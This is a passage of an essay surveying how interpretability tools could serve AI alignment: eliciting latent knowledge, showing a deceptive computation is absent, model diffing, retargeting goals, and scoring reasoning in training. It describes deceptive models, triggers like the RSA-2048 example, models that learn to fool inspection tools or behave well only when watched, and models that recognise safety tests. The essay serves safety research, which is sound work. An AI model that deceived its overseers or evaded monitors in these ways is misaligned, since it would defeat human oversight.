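Researchers who want to know what an attention head does can study one part of a model at a time, starting with the parts that are easiest to explain. To rule out a plan to deceive us anywhere in the model, they would need to check every part. Hubinger calls the first best-case transparency and the second worst-case transparency, although "partial" and "comprehensive" might be clearer names. By a deceptive model he means one that behaves well in training because it understands the training process and acts to manipulate it, not one that merely makes false statements.

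The table has no separate level for inspecting a finished deceptive model. Hubinger suspects that the only realistic way to understand such a model is to follow its training closely enough to see it planning to evade the tools.

He also points out that a team in the middle row, whose tools work only on models that aren't deceptive, can't use those tools to establish that its model isn't deceptive. The team therefore can't tell whether its tools are good enough for the model it has.

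### Answering a question about what the model knows

Suppose a model predicts what a security camera will show, and its owner uses the predictions to choose actions that protect a diamond. If a thief plans to steal the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, the model may predict the theft, but the image it predicts will still show a diamond. The problem of getting the model to report the theft is called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK).

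An obvious approach is to add a reporter, a component that answers questions using the model's activations, and train it on cases where people know the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training:

| What happens | A reporter that states what the model knows | A reporter that predicts what a viewer would believe |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays, and the camera works | "Safe" | "Safe" |
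| A thief takes it, and the camera works | "Stolen" | "Stolen" |
| A thief takes it and deceives the camera | "Stolen" | "Safe" |

People can supply correct answers only for the first two rows, where the reporters agree. More such examples wouldn't separate the reporters, so the tool has to distinguish them by how they work. Faithfulness is therefore the most important requirement for this service, and a high score on questions that people can already answer is little evidence of faithfulness.

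Activation Oracles are the nearest existing tool, but researchers train them on questions with known answers, so the same doubt applies. Google DeepMind's probe for harmful requests was almost perfect on unfamiliar data, which shows how well a method can answer a single question when people can label examples. Existing tools fall short on questions whose answers people can't check. Researchers could measure this shortfall by showing the people who label the training examples footage from only one camera, and scoring the reporter with a second, hidden camera.

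A lie detector for AI would be a narrower version of this service. It could be very accurate and still hard to use. Suppose it catches 99% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest statements. If a model makes 10,000 statements a day and ten of them are lies, the detector flags about ten lies and 100 honest statements, so only one flag in eleven is correct. It also misses a lie about every ten days. Even a perfect detector wouldn't reveal information the model left out, and a model could still mislead people with carefully chosen true statements.

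### Showing that a computation is absent

Testing can't establish that a model will never behave badly, because the bad behavior could depend on an input that no tester can produce. For example, RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, and finding its two prime factors is far beyond any tester's computing power. A model could behave well until those factors appeared in its input, which would be a sign that it was running in the distant future rather than in a test. A tool would have to find that condition inside the model to detect the problem.

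Completeness and assurance matter most here. If the tool wrongly reports that a computation may be present, the company loses time or discards a model it could have used. Wrongly reporting that the computation is absent is worse, because the company then releases a dangerous model with more confidence than before. Users can therefore accept many false alarms to keep the second error very rare, provided some useful models still pass.

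Showing that false clearances are rare takes a lot of evidence. If researchers plant a computation in each of n models and the tool finds it every time, they can be 95% confident that the tool's miss rate is below about 3/n. A perfect record on the 56 AuditBench models would therefore show only that the miss rate was below about 5%, and the actual bound would be weaker because those models share 14 behaviours and so are not independent tests. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% would take a perfect record on about 3,000 models. The planted computations would also have to resemble the ones that arise in ordinary training.

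A proof would avoid this problem, but researchers have produced such guarantees only for very small networks and for properties they could define exactly, and "no deception" has no exact definition. Hubinger suggests looking instead for a precursor, something simpler that deception requires. For example, if a model had to plan far ahead to deceive its developers, showing that it doesn't plan far ahead would be enough.

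This works only if deception requires the precursor. Hubinger notes that a model with a short planning horizon might still cooperate with later versions of itself and so behave like one that plans further ahead. Users may also want the precursor, since many useful jobs involve long-term plans. Some precursors may be impossible to eliminate. For example, a model that designs a bus network can hardly avoid representing its riders.

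### Comparing two models

A company that trusts its current model may need to know only what changed in the next one. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), Hubinger reports that Olah's team, then at OpenAI, was working on "model diffing", which aims to compare models systematically in terms of high-level concepts. Hubinger adds that an overseer could use such comparisons to follow how a model changes during training.

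The output must describe differences in what the models do, as well as in their parts. Changing one weight turned the XOR network into an "or" network without changing what either unit in its first layer detects, so comparing features would miss the difference. In a large model, even a short round of training can change billions of weights slightly, and an accurate list of those changes would be useless.

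Completeness matters here too, but only for the differences between the models, so the task is smaller than fully explaining either one. Researchers also need to check that the reported differences depend on the trained models. Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same model find partly different dictionaries, so an apparent difference between two models may come from the tool. Researchers can test for this by running the whole comparison on two identical copies of a model, where every reported difference is a false alarm.

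Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) are a promising start, because an NLA trained on the original model usually still works on lightly retrained copies and can reveal a secret word that a copy has learned. These cases are easy, since short, narrow training tends to leave clear traces. A company would more often want to compare models that differ in size, data and design. Comparing models also can't reveal a fault that they share.

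### Finding and changing what the model aims at

*Giving AIs safe motivations* (Carlsmith, 2025) explains why behaviour may be a poor guide to a capable model's goals. Developers want to know whether the model would reject a real opportunity to take control, but they can't safely give it one to find out. They have to generalise from safe tests instead, and they may not get a second chance if they are wrong. If they could read the model's goals directly, they would have a better basis for predicting what it would do.

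Reading a goal doesn't automatically make it possible to change it. A company could discover that its model was planning to deceive people and have no reliable way to make it stop. John Wentworth's proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), which he calls "Just Retarget the Search", requires both abilities:

1. Find the model's internal concept for whatever we want it to aim at, such as what its user intends.
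2. Find the internal process that searches for ways to reach a goal.
3. Connect that process to the chosen concept.

Wentworth argues that this would completely solve the problem of getting a chosen goal into a model. It would leave open which goal to choose. He doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous. He also expects developers would have to redirect the search repeatedly during training, so that the model never became capable while it had the wrong goal. He guesses that a model is more likely to have a usable concept of its user's intention than of human values.

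The proposal assumes that the model has concepts close enough to ours for people to find the right one, which Wentworth calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. It also assumes that the model has a general search process that can accept a different goal. Wentworth argues that if either assumption fails, many rival proposals would face problems too, and that a model without such a search process might be less dangerous.

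One commenter on the post doubts that models work this way. A model can't examine every possible plan, so it might consider ten plans or a million and choose the best. Most of the intelligence would then lie in producing the plans. If a delivery model generates ten routes, all designed to be fast, changing its final criterion to safety gives only the safest of those ten fast routes.

Another commenter gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with specialised knowledge about winning. Someone could give it the goal of keeping as many pawns as possible instead, but it would do this badly because much of that knowledge would be useless.

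Wentworth replies that many shortcuts depend on the environment rather than the goal. In a maze, for example, the straight-line distance between two points is a useful guide wherever the exit is. He adds that people use the same general abilities for very different tasks at work, from finding housing at short notice to organising online events. He concedes that the search may call itself to solve smaller problems, so developers would have to change only the outermost goal and leave the goals of the smaller problems free to vary.

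Current methods can influence particular choices. For example, an edited NLA description made Opus 4.6 choose odd numbers more often, but the effect was fragile and concerned a reward described in a single prompt. The teams that identified a hidden objective in the 2025 auditing game didn't have to locate it in the network or replace it. No one has yet shown an edit that changes what a model pursues across many unfamiliar situations while leaving its abilities intact. Such an edit would need an unusually faithful explanation, because small errors in the description could lead developers to install a slightly wrong goal.

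### Extracting knowledge with microscope AI

Olah's idea of microscope AI is to train a model to make predictions and then learn from its insides instead of letting it act. Hubinger's account compares Google Translate with a tool that would give people access to all the knowledge of language implicit in it. Such a tool might teach a linguist something about grammar. People would still decide what to do with the knowledge, so nobody would have to give a powerful model control over anything.

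Legibility matters more for this service than for any other. Olah believes researchers could in principle turn a network into code that people can understand, but he accepts that the code might be as large as the Linux kernel, which has tens of millions of lines. Somebody would still have to find the useful part in code that long.

Reading a model's beliefs faithfully is also not enough, because the beliefs themselves can be wrong. If the tool reads beliefs correctly 90% of the time and 90% of those beliefs are true, only about 81% of the extracted claims will be correct readings of true beliefs, assuming the errors are independent. People could check a claim about chemistry with an experiment, but they would have more trouble checking one about the effects of a policy over 50 years.

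Researchers have already learned a method from a network in one small case, where the network used Fourier transforms to do modular addition. In the AlphaZero study, researchers went further and taught grandmasters concepts from a program that played better than they did. But the lessons consisted of AlphaZero's own solutions to chess positions, so they depended on running the program. With a much stronger interpretation tool, the researchers could also have explained why the moves worked.

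In *Alignment and Interpretability*, a FAR.AI talk, Been Kim hopes that people could learn the reasoning behind "move 37", a famously surprising move by the Go program AlphaGo, and do the same in medicine and science. She argues against starting with what people already understand and hoping the rest will follow. Her argument is a good reason to test whether tools can extract knowledge people lack, although the results are harder to verify.

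Even Olah expects microscope AI to be outcompeted by systems that act for themselves, so he puts more hope in other uses of interpretability. He thinks it might still be practical if AI developers came to value understanding more, or if the leading group was far enough ahead to accept a slower method. Using a model this way would also require the absence service, since training it only to predict doesn't guarantee that it has no goals of its own.

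### Scoring the reasoning during training

Developers usually reward a model for its answers. A tool that could score the model's reasoning would let them reward it for reaching the right answers for the right reasons, which Olah compares to asking students to show their work. He and his co-authors warned that the model might instead learn to make its reasoning look right in the tool.

Robustness to optimisation is therefore the central requirement. In Hubinger's example, a tool detects whether a model cares about gold coins. If developers penalise the model whenever the tool reports that it does, the reports should stop only when the model no longer cares about gold coins. A specification has to state how often the tool may be wrong at the end of training. Its accuracy at the start is of little use, because training can then change the model in ways the tool misses.

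Hubinger expects the best protection would be understanding each change as training makes it. Researchers could then tell whether a change improved the model's reasoning or exploited a flaw in the tool. He thinks ordinary training is easier to guard against than a deceptive model, because training makes small, local changes while a deceptive model could plan ahead. For example, even without knowing how the tools worked, the model could decide to behave well until something very unusual happened. He acknowledges that training is harder to guard against in other ways, since it acts directly on the model's internals and uses far more computing power.

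In 2022, Hubinger described progress on tools that survive this pressure as essentially nonexistent. Goodfire's use of probes to reduce hallucinations is better evidence of progress than anything available then, because the probes remained useful after training. But it doesn't fully provide this service, because the probes used for grading ran on a frozen copy of the original model. They couldn't detect a change in the new model's reasoning that didn't affect the text it wrote.

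One smaller experiment Hubinger suggests is to train a small model until all its attention heads score highly on a measure used to identify heads that copy text. Researchers could then check whether the heads only copy text or also do other work while still scoring highly. Repeating this with different measures would show which fail first, without using a dangerous model.

### What the services assume about networks

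Retargeting needs the most favourable internal organisation, because researchers must be able to separate the model's goal from its knowledge and abilities. If the model's aims are spread over thousands of habits, there may be no distinct goal to redirect. If Neel Nanda's guess is right and models combine some clean structure with a long tail of special cases, retargeting could partly succeed, but the special cases could still produce behaviour that serves the old aims.

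Answering questions and extracting knowledge require concepts that people can understand or translate, but not a separable goal. There is some reason for optimism about extracting knowledge of the everyday world, because a model that predicts what happens to potatoes has to represent something that corresponds to potatoes. Nothing similar forces its goals to resemble ours, so reading its predictions could work even if reading its goals doesn't. Those predictions could also expose some deception, since a model that plans to deceive people has to predict what they will notice.

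Olah suspects that this correspondence changes as models become more capable. He thinks moderately capable models have confused concepts, which become clearer as models improve to around human level. Beyond that, the concepts may stay clear but become alien to people. Carlsmith has the same worry about superhuman systems and adds that some of what they compute may have no explanation shorter than the computation itself. Hubinger thinks interpretation could stay useful for more capable models if AI assisted the people doing it.

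Among the uses of a stronger tool, comparing a model with a lightly retrained copy requires the fewest assumptions, because the two start out organised in the same way. Showing that a model lacks a particular computation requires researchers to know every form that computation could take, or to find a precursor common to all of them. The assumptions behind a training signal depend on what its score measures. A score for the model's goals would require a goal that can be separated from the rest of the model, as would retargeting the model to a different goal.

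Developers could also build systems so that some of these assumptions hold. Carlsmith describes agents made from several models that communicate in readable text. People could then read and edit the parts of the system's goals and reasoning that appear in the text. This helps only if the text reflects what drives the system, and the models themselves could remain opaque. Carlsmith expects such systems to eventually cost more or perform worse, though he thinks they might sometimes be worth using anyway.

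### Amodei's target for 2027

In 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set a goal for interpretability to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. A tool could meet this goal and still miss the worst problem, so the goal is weaker than showing that a problem is absent. Meeting it would still take more than answering investigators' questions, because they often don't know what to ask.

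The published results fall well short of the target. NLAs helped Anthropic trace one unplanted fault, Opus 4.6's replies in the wrong language, to the model's training data. The other results come from audits of models with planted flaws. Agents that had NLAs but no training data still failed at least 85% of the time, and tools that read or change activations didn't reliably help on AuditBench. Most human teams succeeded in the 2025 game, but they were looking for one flaw in one model and could use other evidence. A more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

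The target's wording also makes it hard to judge whether anyone has reached it. A tool that finds 19 bad habits in a model but misses its one hidden goal has detected 95% of the model's problems. A more useful target would specify the kinds of problem to detect, with a detection rate and a false-alarm rate for each. It would also require testing the tool on flaws planted by people outside the company, and comparing the results with those of investigators who had the same time and computing power but couldn't look inside the model.

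## What alignment proposals could do with such a tool

The best available evidence of what future alignment proposals will need from an interpretation tool is what existing proposals need. Kirk and colleagues collected some of this evidence in 2020 by examining three plans for training powerful AI and one danger that could affect any of them.

### Iterated distillation and amplification

Iterated amplification starts with a weak model that people trust, then repeats two steps. In amplification, a person answers hard questions with the model's help. Someone deciding whether a city should build a tram line might ask the model separately about costs, passengers and alternatives, then combine the answers. In distillation, developers train a new model to imitate the answers the person and the old model produced together. The new model then helps the person with harder questions.

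*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) explains that perfect imitation would lead towards a huge tree of people consulting one another. Developers might be able to make such a tree safe, because they choose the people and what those people do. But real imitation is imperfect, and a new model could match the answers in training while aiming at something else.

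Kirk and colleagues therefore want a tool that checks whether each new model is faithful to the overseer it imitates. The tool wouldn't have to explain any model completely. If people trust the initial model, and the tool confirms that no round made things worse, they can trust the last model too. However, the risk of having missed a harmful change grows with each round. If each round has a 1% chance of introducing a harmful change that the tool misses, the chance of at least one such change after 50 rounds is about 40%.

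In one version of the plan, the person and the earlier model inspect the new model together. This combined overseer is at least as strong as anything the new model learned to imitate, but Hubinger warns that the new model could still end up stronger than its targets, or that deception could be easier to hide than to detect. He suggests checking instead that the model is myopic, which would rule out a precursor of deception. A myopic model chooses its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to the overseer's answer, and ignores the consequences.

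Developers could also train the model on the overseer's verdicts throughout, which Hubinger calls relaxed adversarial training. This might stop deception from developing, but the model might instead learn to pass the inspection.

### Debate

In debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers in front of a judge. The plan works only if the truth is easier to defend than a lie. Kirk and colleagues leave that question mostly to game theory and social science, and think interpretability can help more with detecting whether a debater is lying in any given debate.

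To assess whether a debater is lying, a judge may need only a local explanation of one move. For example, influence functions estimate which training examples most affected a decision. If the most influential example is a debate that the model won by lying undetected, the judge has some reason to suspect another lie. Punishing the lies that a tool detects might make debaters honest, but Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that it might only make them better at lying.

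Hubinger describes a version of debate in which the debaters use the tool on each other and can win by showing the judge evidence of bad reasoning. However, the second debater has to defend an answer it thinks less likely, so a detector of insincere arguments would flag it even when it debates as intended. Debaters also need examples of deception to learn what to look for, but developers want to avoid producing deceptive models. Models with planted flaws could supply only imperfect examples.

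### Recursive reward modelling

In recursive reward modelling, developers train a reward model to predict how people would rate an AI's behaviour. They use the model's scores to train an AI, which then helps people rate the next one. For instance, an AI good at checking facts could help someone judge a long report written by its successor.

A tool that compares successive reward models would be useful here too. The helper AI could also inspect the new AI's internals and score its reasoning as well as its behaviour. This scoring would have to be robust to optimisation.

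### Searching for a misaligned inner optimiser

Training is a search for a model that scores well. The resulting model may also search for ways to reach a goal, and researchers call such a model a mesa-optimiser. Its goal can differ from the one its developers intended. Suppose they train a robot in mazes whose exits are always green. The robot could learn to plan routes to green objects rather than to exits. This would work in the training mazes, but in a maze with a red exit and a green bin, the robot would go to the bin.

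Researchers want to know whether a particular model contains a misaligned optimiser, and whether a particular way of training tends to produce them. Answering the second question requires tools that track training as it happens. Kirk and colleagues mention influence functions and loss change allocation, which estimates how much each weight's changes contributed to the model's improvement. They also hope for tools that analyse the model's structure without running it, since a dangerous model might behave well whenever people are watching.

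They warn that a filter could do more harm than good if the optimisers it misses are especially malicious. Selection could then favour them, as in the earlier screening example.

The four cases place different demands on a tool:

| Proposal or problem | What the tool must explain | Models studied | Reader | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated distillation and amplification | The whole model | Each new model compared with the one before | A person helped by the earlier model | Every round |
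| Debate | One move | One debater | A human or AI judge, or the other debater | Every debate |
| Recursive reward modelling | The whole model | Successive reward models, or one AI when scoring its reasoning | People, or the helper AI alone | Throughout training |
| Inner optimisers | The whole model and how training shaped it | One | Researchers or an AI overseer | Once per training method, and again for each model |

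The first three also raise questions that researchers need to answer only once, such as whether a given form of distillation preserves good behaviour.

### Programs that read each other's code

Open-source game theory studies what happens when programs can read each other's source code before they act. Suppose two programs each choose whether to cooperate. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 3. A program that can't see the other's code does better by refusing, whatever the other does.

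A program could follow the rule "cooperate if the other program's code is identical to mine, and otherwise refuse". Two copies of it cooperate and get 2 points each. Neither owner can gain by switching to different code, because the remaining copy would then refuse and the new program would get at most 1 point.

This rule is fragile, since one extra blank line in the code would end the cooperation. A more flexible program cooperates if it can prove from the other program's code that the other will cooperate with it. Two such programs needn't be identical. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, shows that both can find the proof if they have enough time to search, even though their reasoning looks circular.

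If the players are neural networks, their code includes billions of weights. A fluent description of what a network seems to value wouldn't support a proof, so this use needs a formal definition of understanding an algorithm, including how much an explanation may leave out. The compact proofs about networks that pick the largest number are a small step in this direction. A tool that met the needs of all four cases in the table could still fail here.

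### What an unknown proposal is likely to need

If many different proposals need the same service, a new proposal will probably need it too, so that service is more likely to be useful than one built for a single plan. Nearly all of Hubinger's eleven proposals involve checking a model's internals. Three have "transparency tools" in their names, and in a fourth an overseer uses such tools at intervals. Five train on an overseer's verdict. Another is microscope AI, and the last, STEM AI, trains a model only on science, engineering and mathematics and uses tools to check that it isn't reasoning about anything else, such as how to manipulate people. The Alignment Forum's *AI Oversight* counts slightly differently and finds this kind of oversight in nine of the eleven.

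The eleven proposals are not independent evidence, because several are variants of amplification and Hubinger wrote every description himself. He says the proposals' inventors might not endorse his versions. For example, the original paper on recursive reward modelling made feedback on an AI's reasoning optional and noted that it could be hard to give. So the count partly reflects one researcher's view that each proposal needed protection against bad inner goals.

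Researchers also have to weigh how many proposals need a tool against how hard it is to build. As an invented example, suppose 70% of future proposals would need a tool that can show a dangerous computation is absent, but researchers have only a 5% chance of building one. Suppose 40% would need a comparison tool, which researchers have a 30% chance of building. The chance that the tool exists and the chosen proposal needs it is 3.5% for the first and 12% for the second, so a tool that fewer proposals need can be the better one to work on.

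Comparison also depends less on the details of the plan than the other services, which need something specific, such as a debate to judge or a goal to change. Even if every proposal from 2020 turned out to be useless, almost any developer would eventually replace one model with another and want to know what changed.

### What became of the needs named in 2020

Model diffing, which aims to supply the comparisons that Kirk and colleagues wanted, is now an active research area. One common method is the crosscoder, which extends the sparse autoencoder to several models at once. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes how it works. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder describes their activations with a single list of amounts. Each dictionary item has a separate direction for each model, and training minimises the total reconstruction error:

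$$\sum_m\lVert h_m-\hat h_m\rVert^2$$

Here h is model m's activation and the version with a hat is its reconstruction. To find out which model an item belongs to, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

$$\frac{\lVert d_2\rVert}{\lVert d_1\rVert+\lVert d_2\rVert}$$

A score near 0 means that only the first model uses the item, and a score near 1 means that only the second does. An item that both models use equally scores 0.5. If the lengths are 0.2 and 1.8, the score is 0.9, so the item belongs mostly to the second model.

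The usual sparsity penalty in crosscoders can make shared features look as if they belong to one model, so *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* limits the number of active items instead. Crosscoders can also miss real differences, because training favours items that both models share. A shared item reduces two reconstruction errors, while an item for one model reduces only one. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) discusses this bias and extends the method to models with different designs. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), the extended method finds large, stable differences, but existing crosscoders aren't sensitive enough to detect the subtle changes that narrow training makes.

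Some changes are easy to find without a crosscoder. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used simple tools to identify the subject of a model's extra training from its activations. Knowing the subject helps an auditor but doesn't show which features changed the model's behaviour.

Developers are also interested in such tools. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) is about finding behavioural differences in new models. But it is less clear that finding these differences requires looking inside the models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a method based on sparse autoencoders with an improved method in which a language model describes the differences. The two performed about equally well, and the language model usually found more abstract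 differences. The 2020 text was right that people would want comparisons, but this result doesn't support the hope expressed there that interpretability would provide them.

Existing methods for comparing models only partly meet the needs of amplification, in which a new model imitates a person working with the old model. A crosscoder can compare the two models, but it has no activations for the person. If the new model differs from the old one, the crosscoder can't show whether the new model learned the difference from the person or picked it up by accident.

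Researchers have also pursued the idea of scoring a model's internal reasoning during training. Goodfire's use of probes to reduce hallucinations comes closest but only partly meets the need. A program rather than a person used the probes' output, as Kirk and colleagues expected.

Their emphasis on reinforcement learning (RL) agents looks weaker. They expected powerful AI to look more like RL than supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with given answers. So they wanted tools that could handle RL's peculiarities, including untrained parts such as the search AlphaZero uses to examine moves. Today's leading systems are language models that learn first from large amounts of text and later from RL. The prediction was partly right, because RL remains important and many of these models act as agents. But researchers haven't needed separate tools for RL. *Why Does Reinforcement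 Learning Generalize?* (2026), for example, uses the same crosscoder method to compare a base model with a version tuned by RL and with one tuned by supervised learning.

The text also doesn't account for models writing out much of their reasoning in ordinary language, which gives people another way to monitor them. It doesn't discuss models that recognise safety tests, which are now one of the main reasons to want a tool that examines a model's internals. This use arose from how models developed, not from any of the four cases, which gives some support to research without a fixed proposal in mind.

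The record is too short to show that people can predict such needs reliably. The needs that held up best were also the most general, and researchers may have identified them without reading the post.

### Whether other methods would do better

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie doubts that these uses justify the effort. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), he argues that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they can probably do better without it. For example, researchers measured models' performance during training and found that models can suddenly gain the ability to continue repeated patterns. They used interpretability to link this change to induction heads only afterwards.

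Segerie is most confident in rejecting what he calls enumerative safety, the plan of listing every feature in a model and looking for dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a model that would try to use them or to one that recognises them in photographs. A model's awareness of its situation could consist of harmless parts, such as knowledge of the date, the location and what the user needs, and removing those would make the model less useful. Some of the reasoning may also be outside the network, as when a model follows instructions from a recipe book.

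A deceptive model may also have no active plan to deceive when someone inspects it. Segerie quotes Hubinger's comparison with a factory cleaning robot, which has no plan for what to do in a jungle but would still do something if put in one. This is a strong objection to declaring a model safe because no active plan is visible. It is a weaker objection to comparing models or investigating a known fault, because neither requires a complete list of dangerous features.

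He prefers to keep models reasoning in text that people can read. He expects the first AIs near human level to need written reasoning to make any elaborate plan, and he thinks monitoring that text is much easier than reading activations. Later evidence shows weaknesses in both methods. Models often don't mention that they have recognised a test, and the tools that Donnelly and colleagues tried on activations didn't reliably detect this recognition either.

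Segerie also doubts that people can learn much from a network's internals, and points out that Go players learn from a program's moves instead of its weights. The AlphaZero study is a partial counterexample, since researchers found the concepts in the program's activations but taught them through its moves. Segerie is more hopeful about changing a model's goal directly, because that might not require understanding the rest of the model.

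### How much a perfect tool could achieve

If a tool correctly reports that a finished model is dangerous, the developer can decide not to release it but may not know how to build a safer one. Retraining may not help, because a new model made in the same way is likely to have the same fault. If the tool reports that the model is safe, the model would have been just as safe without the check. Meanwhile, a careless competitor could release a dangerous model without using the tool. Segerie adds that nuclear weapons are still dangerous even though physicists understand them very well.

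Kirk and colleagues had already accepted part of this argument, since they thought auditing finished models probably wouldn't solve alignment on its own. But the argument applies only to a tool that gives a verdict on a model's safety and nothing else. Opus 4.6's developers learned what to fix from the descriptions that linked its foreign-language replies to faulty training examples. Clear evidence of danger could also persuade other companies to slow down. Segerie agrees that such evidence would help, but notes that researchers could get it in other ways, such as testing behaviour.

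The limited upside matters most when people choose which field to work in. Segerie reports that 14 of 16 final projects on a 2023 AI safety training course were about interpretability, and he thinks many of those students could do more good elsewhere, such as in governance. One of his strongest critics in the comments agreed that too many junior researchers were probably choosing interpretability. Kirk and colleagues considered this kind of work neglected by mainstream machine learning in 2020, but neglect is now a weaker reason for a newcomer to choose it, even if work on general methods remains rarer than these figures suggest.

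### Judging a tool that has no stated use

The same commenter objected to asking researchers to name a use in advance. Nobody could have described the applications of electricity before anyone understood it, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy by its practical value. On this view, researchers should look for deep problems where experiments can give them quick feedback.

Segerie replied that this argument would justify almost any research, so people still have to examine each agenda's particular difficulties. That seems right, since people remember the famous cases where scientific research found an unexpected use but rarely remember the projects that never found one.

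Researchers trained a network on lists of moves from the board game Othello and found that it kept track of the board, although they had never shown it a board. Changing this internal representation changed the moves the network predicted. Several commenters in the discussion considered this a challenge for existing theories of how networks learn. One of them argued that such discoveries would be more valuable if researchers had a theory they could use to tell which results to expect and which were anomalies.

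Researchers can also test a tool before any proposal uses it. For example, they can measure a comparison tool's accuracy by running it on models with planted changes and on identical copies. These tests can't show whether the tool's findings will matter, so a research programme that runs only such tests deserves less confidence each year.

### The risk of speeding up AI

Understanding a network may help people make it more capable before it helps them make it safe. Segerie thinks this is likely because developers can measure speed and performance more easily than safety. He notes that engineers have made models run faster with a method very similar to the logit lens, an interpretability technique that reads a model's provisional prediction from a middle layer.

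The discovery of induction heads led to better model designs, which Potts cites as evidence that interpretability is useful and Segerie cites as a harm. The alignment researcher Nate Soares has encouraged researchers to keep private any findings that could significantly advance AI's capabilities. Segerie also worries that impressive interpretability results make risky development look responsible and give people a false sense of control.

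Segerie's critic in the comments rejects the general argument that people should avoid useful work because it might encourage others to do something bad. He also argues that designing safe systems requires understanding what happens inside them. Segerie answers that the benefits still have to outweigh the harms. The examples so far show that some findings improve AI systems, but not how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive as a result.

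The risk of making models more powerful also differs between uses. A tool that lets developers choose what a model learns could make training more efficient, and reducing a model's false statements in itself makes it more useful. A test for a planted backdoor offers much less to someone who only wants a more powerful model, so researchers could publish it more freely than a tool for controlling what models learn. But if a company keeps any such tool secret, outsiders can't check whether it works, and the company could cite its results as evidence of safety without anyone being able to challenge them.
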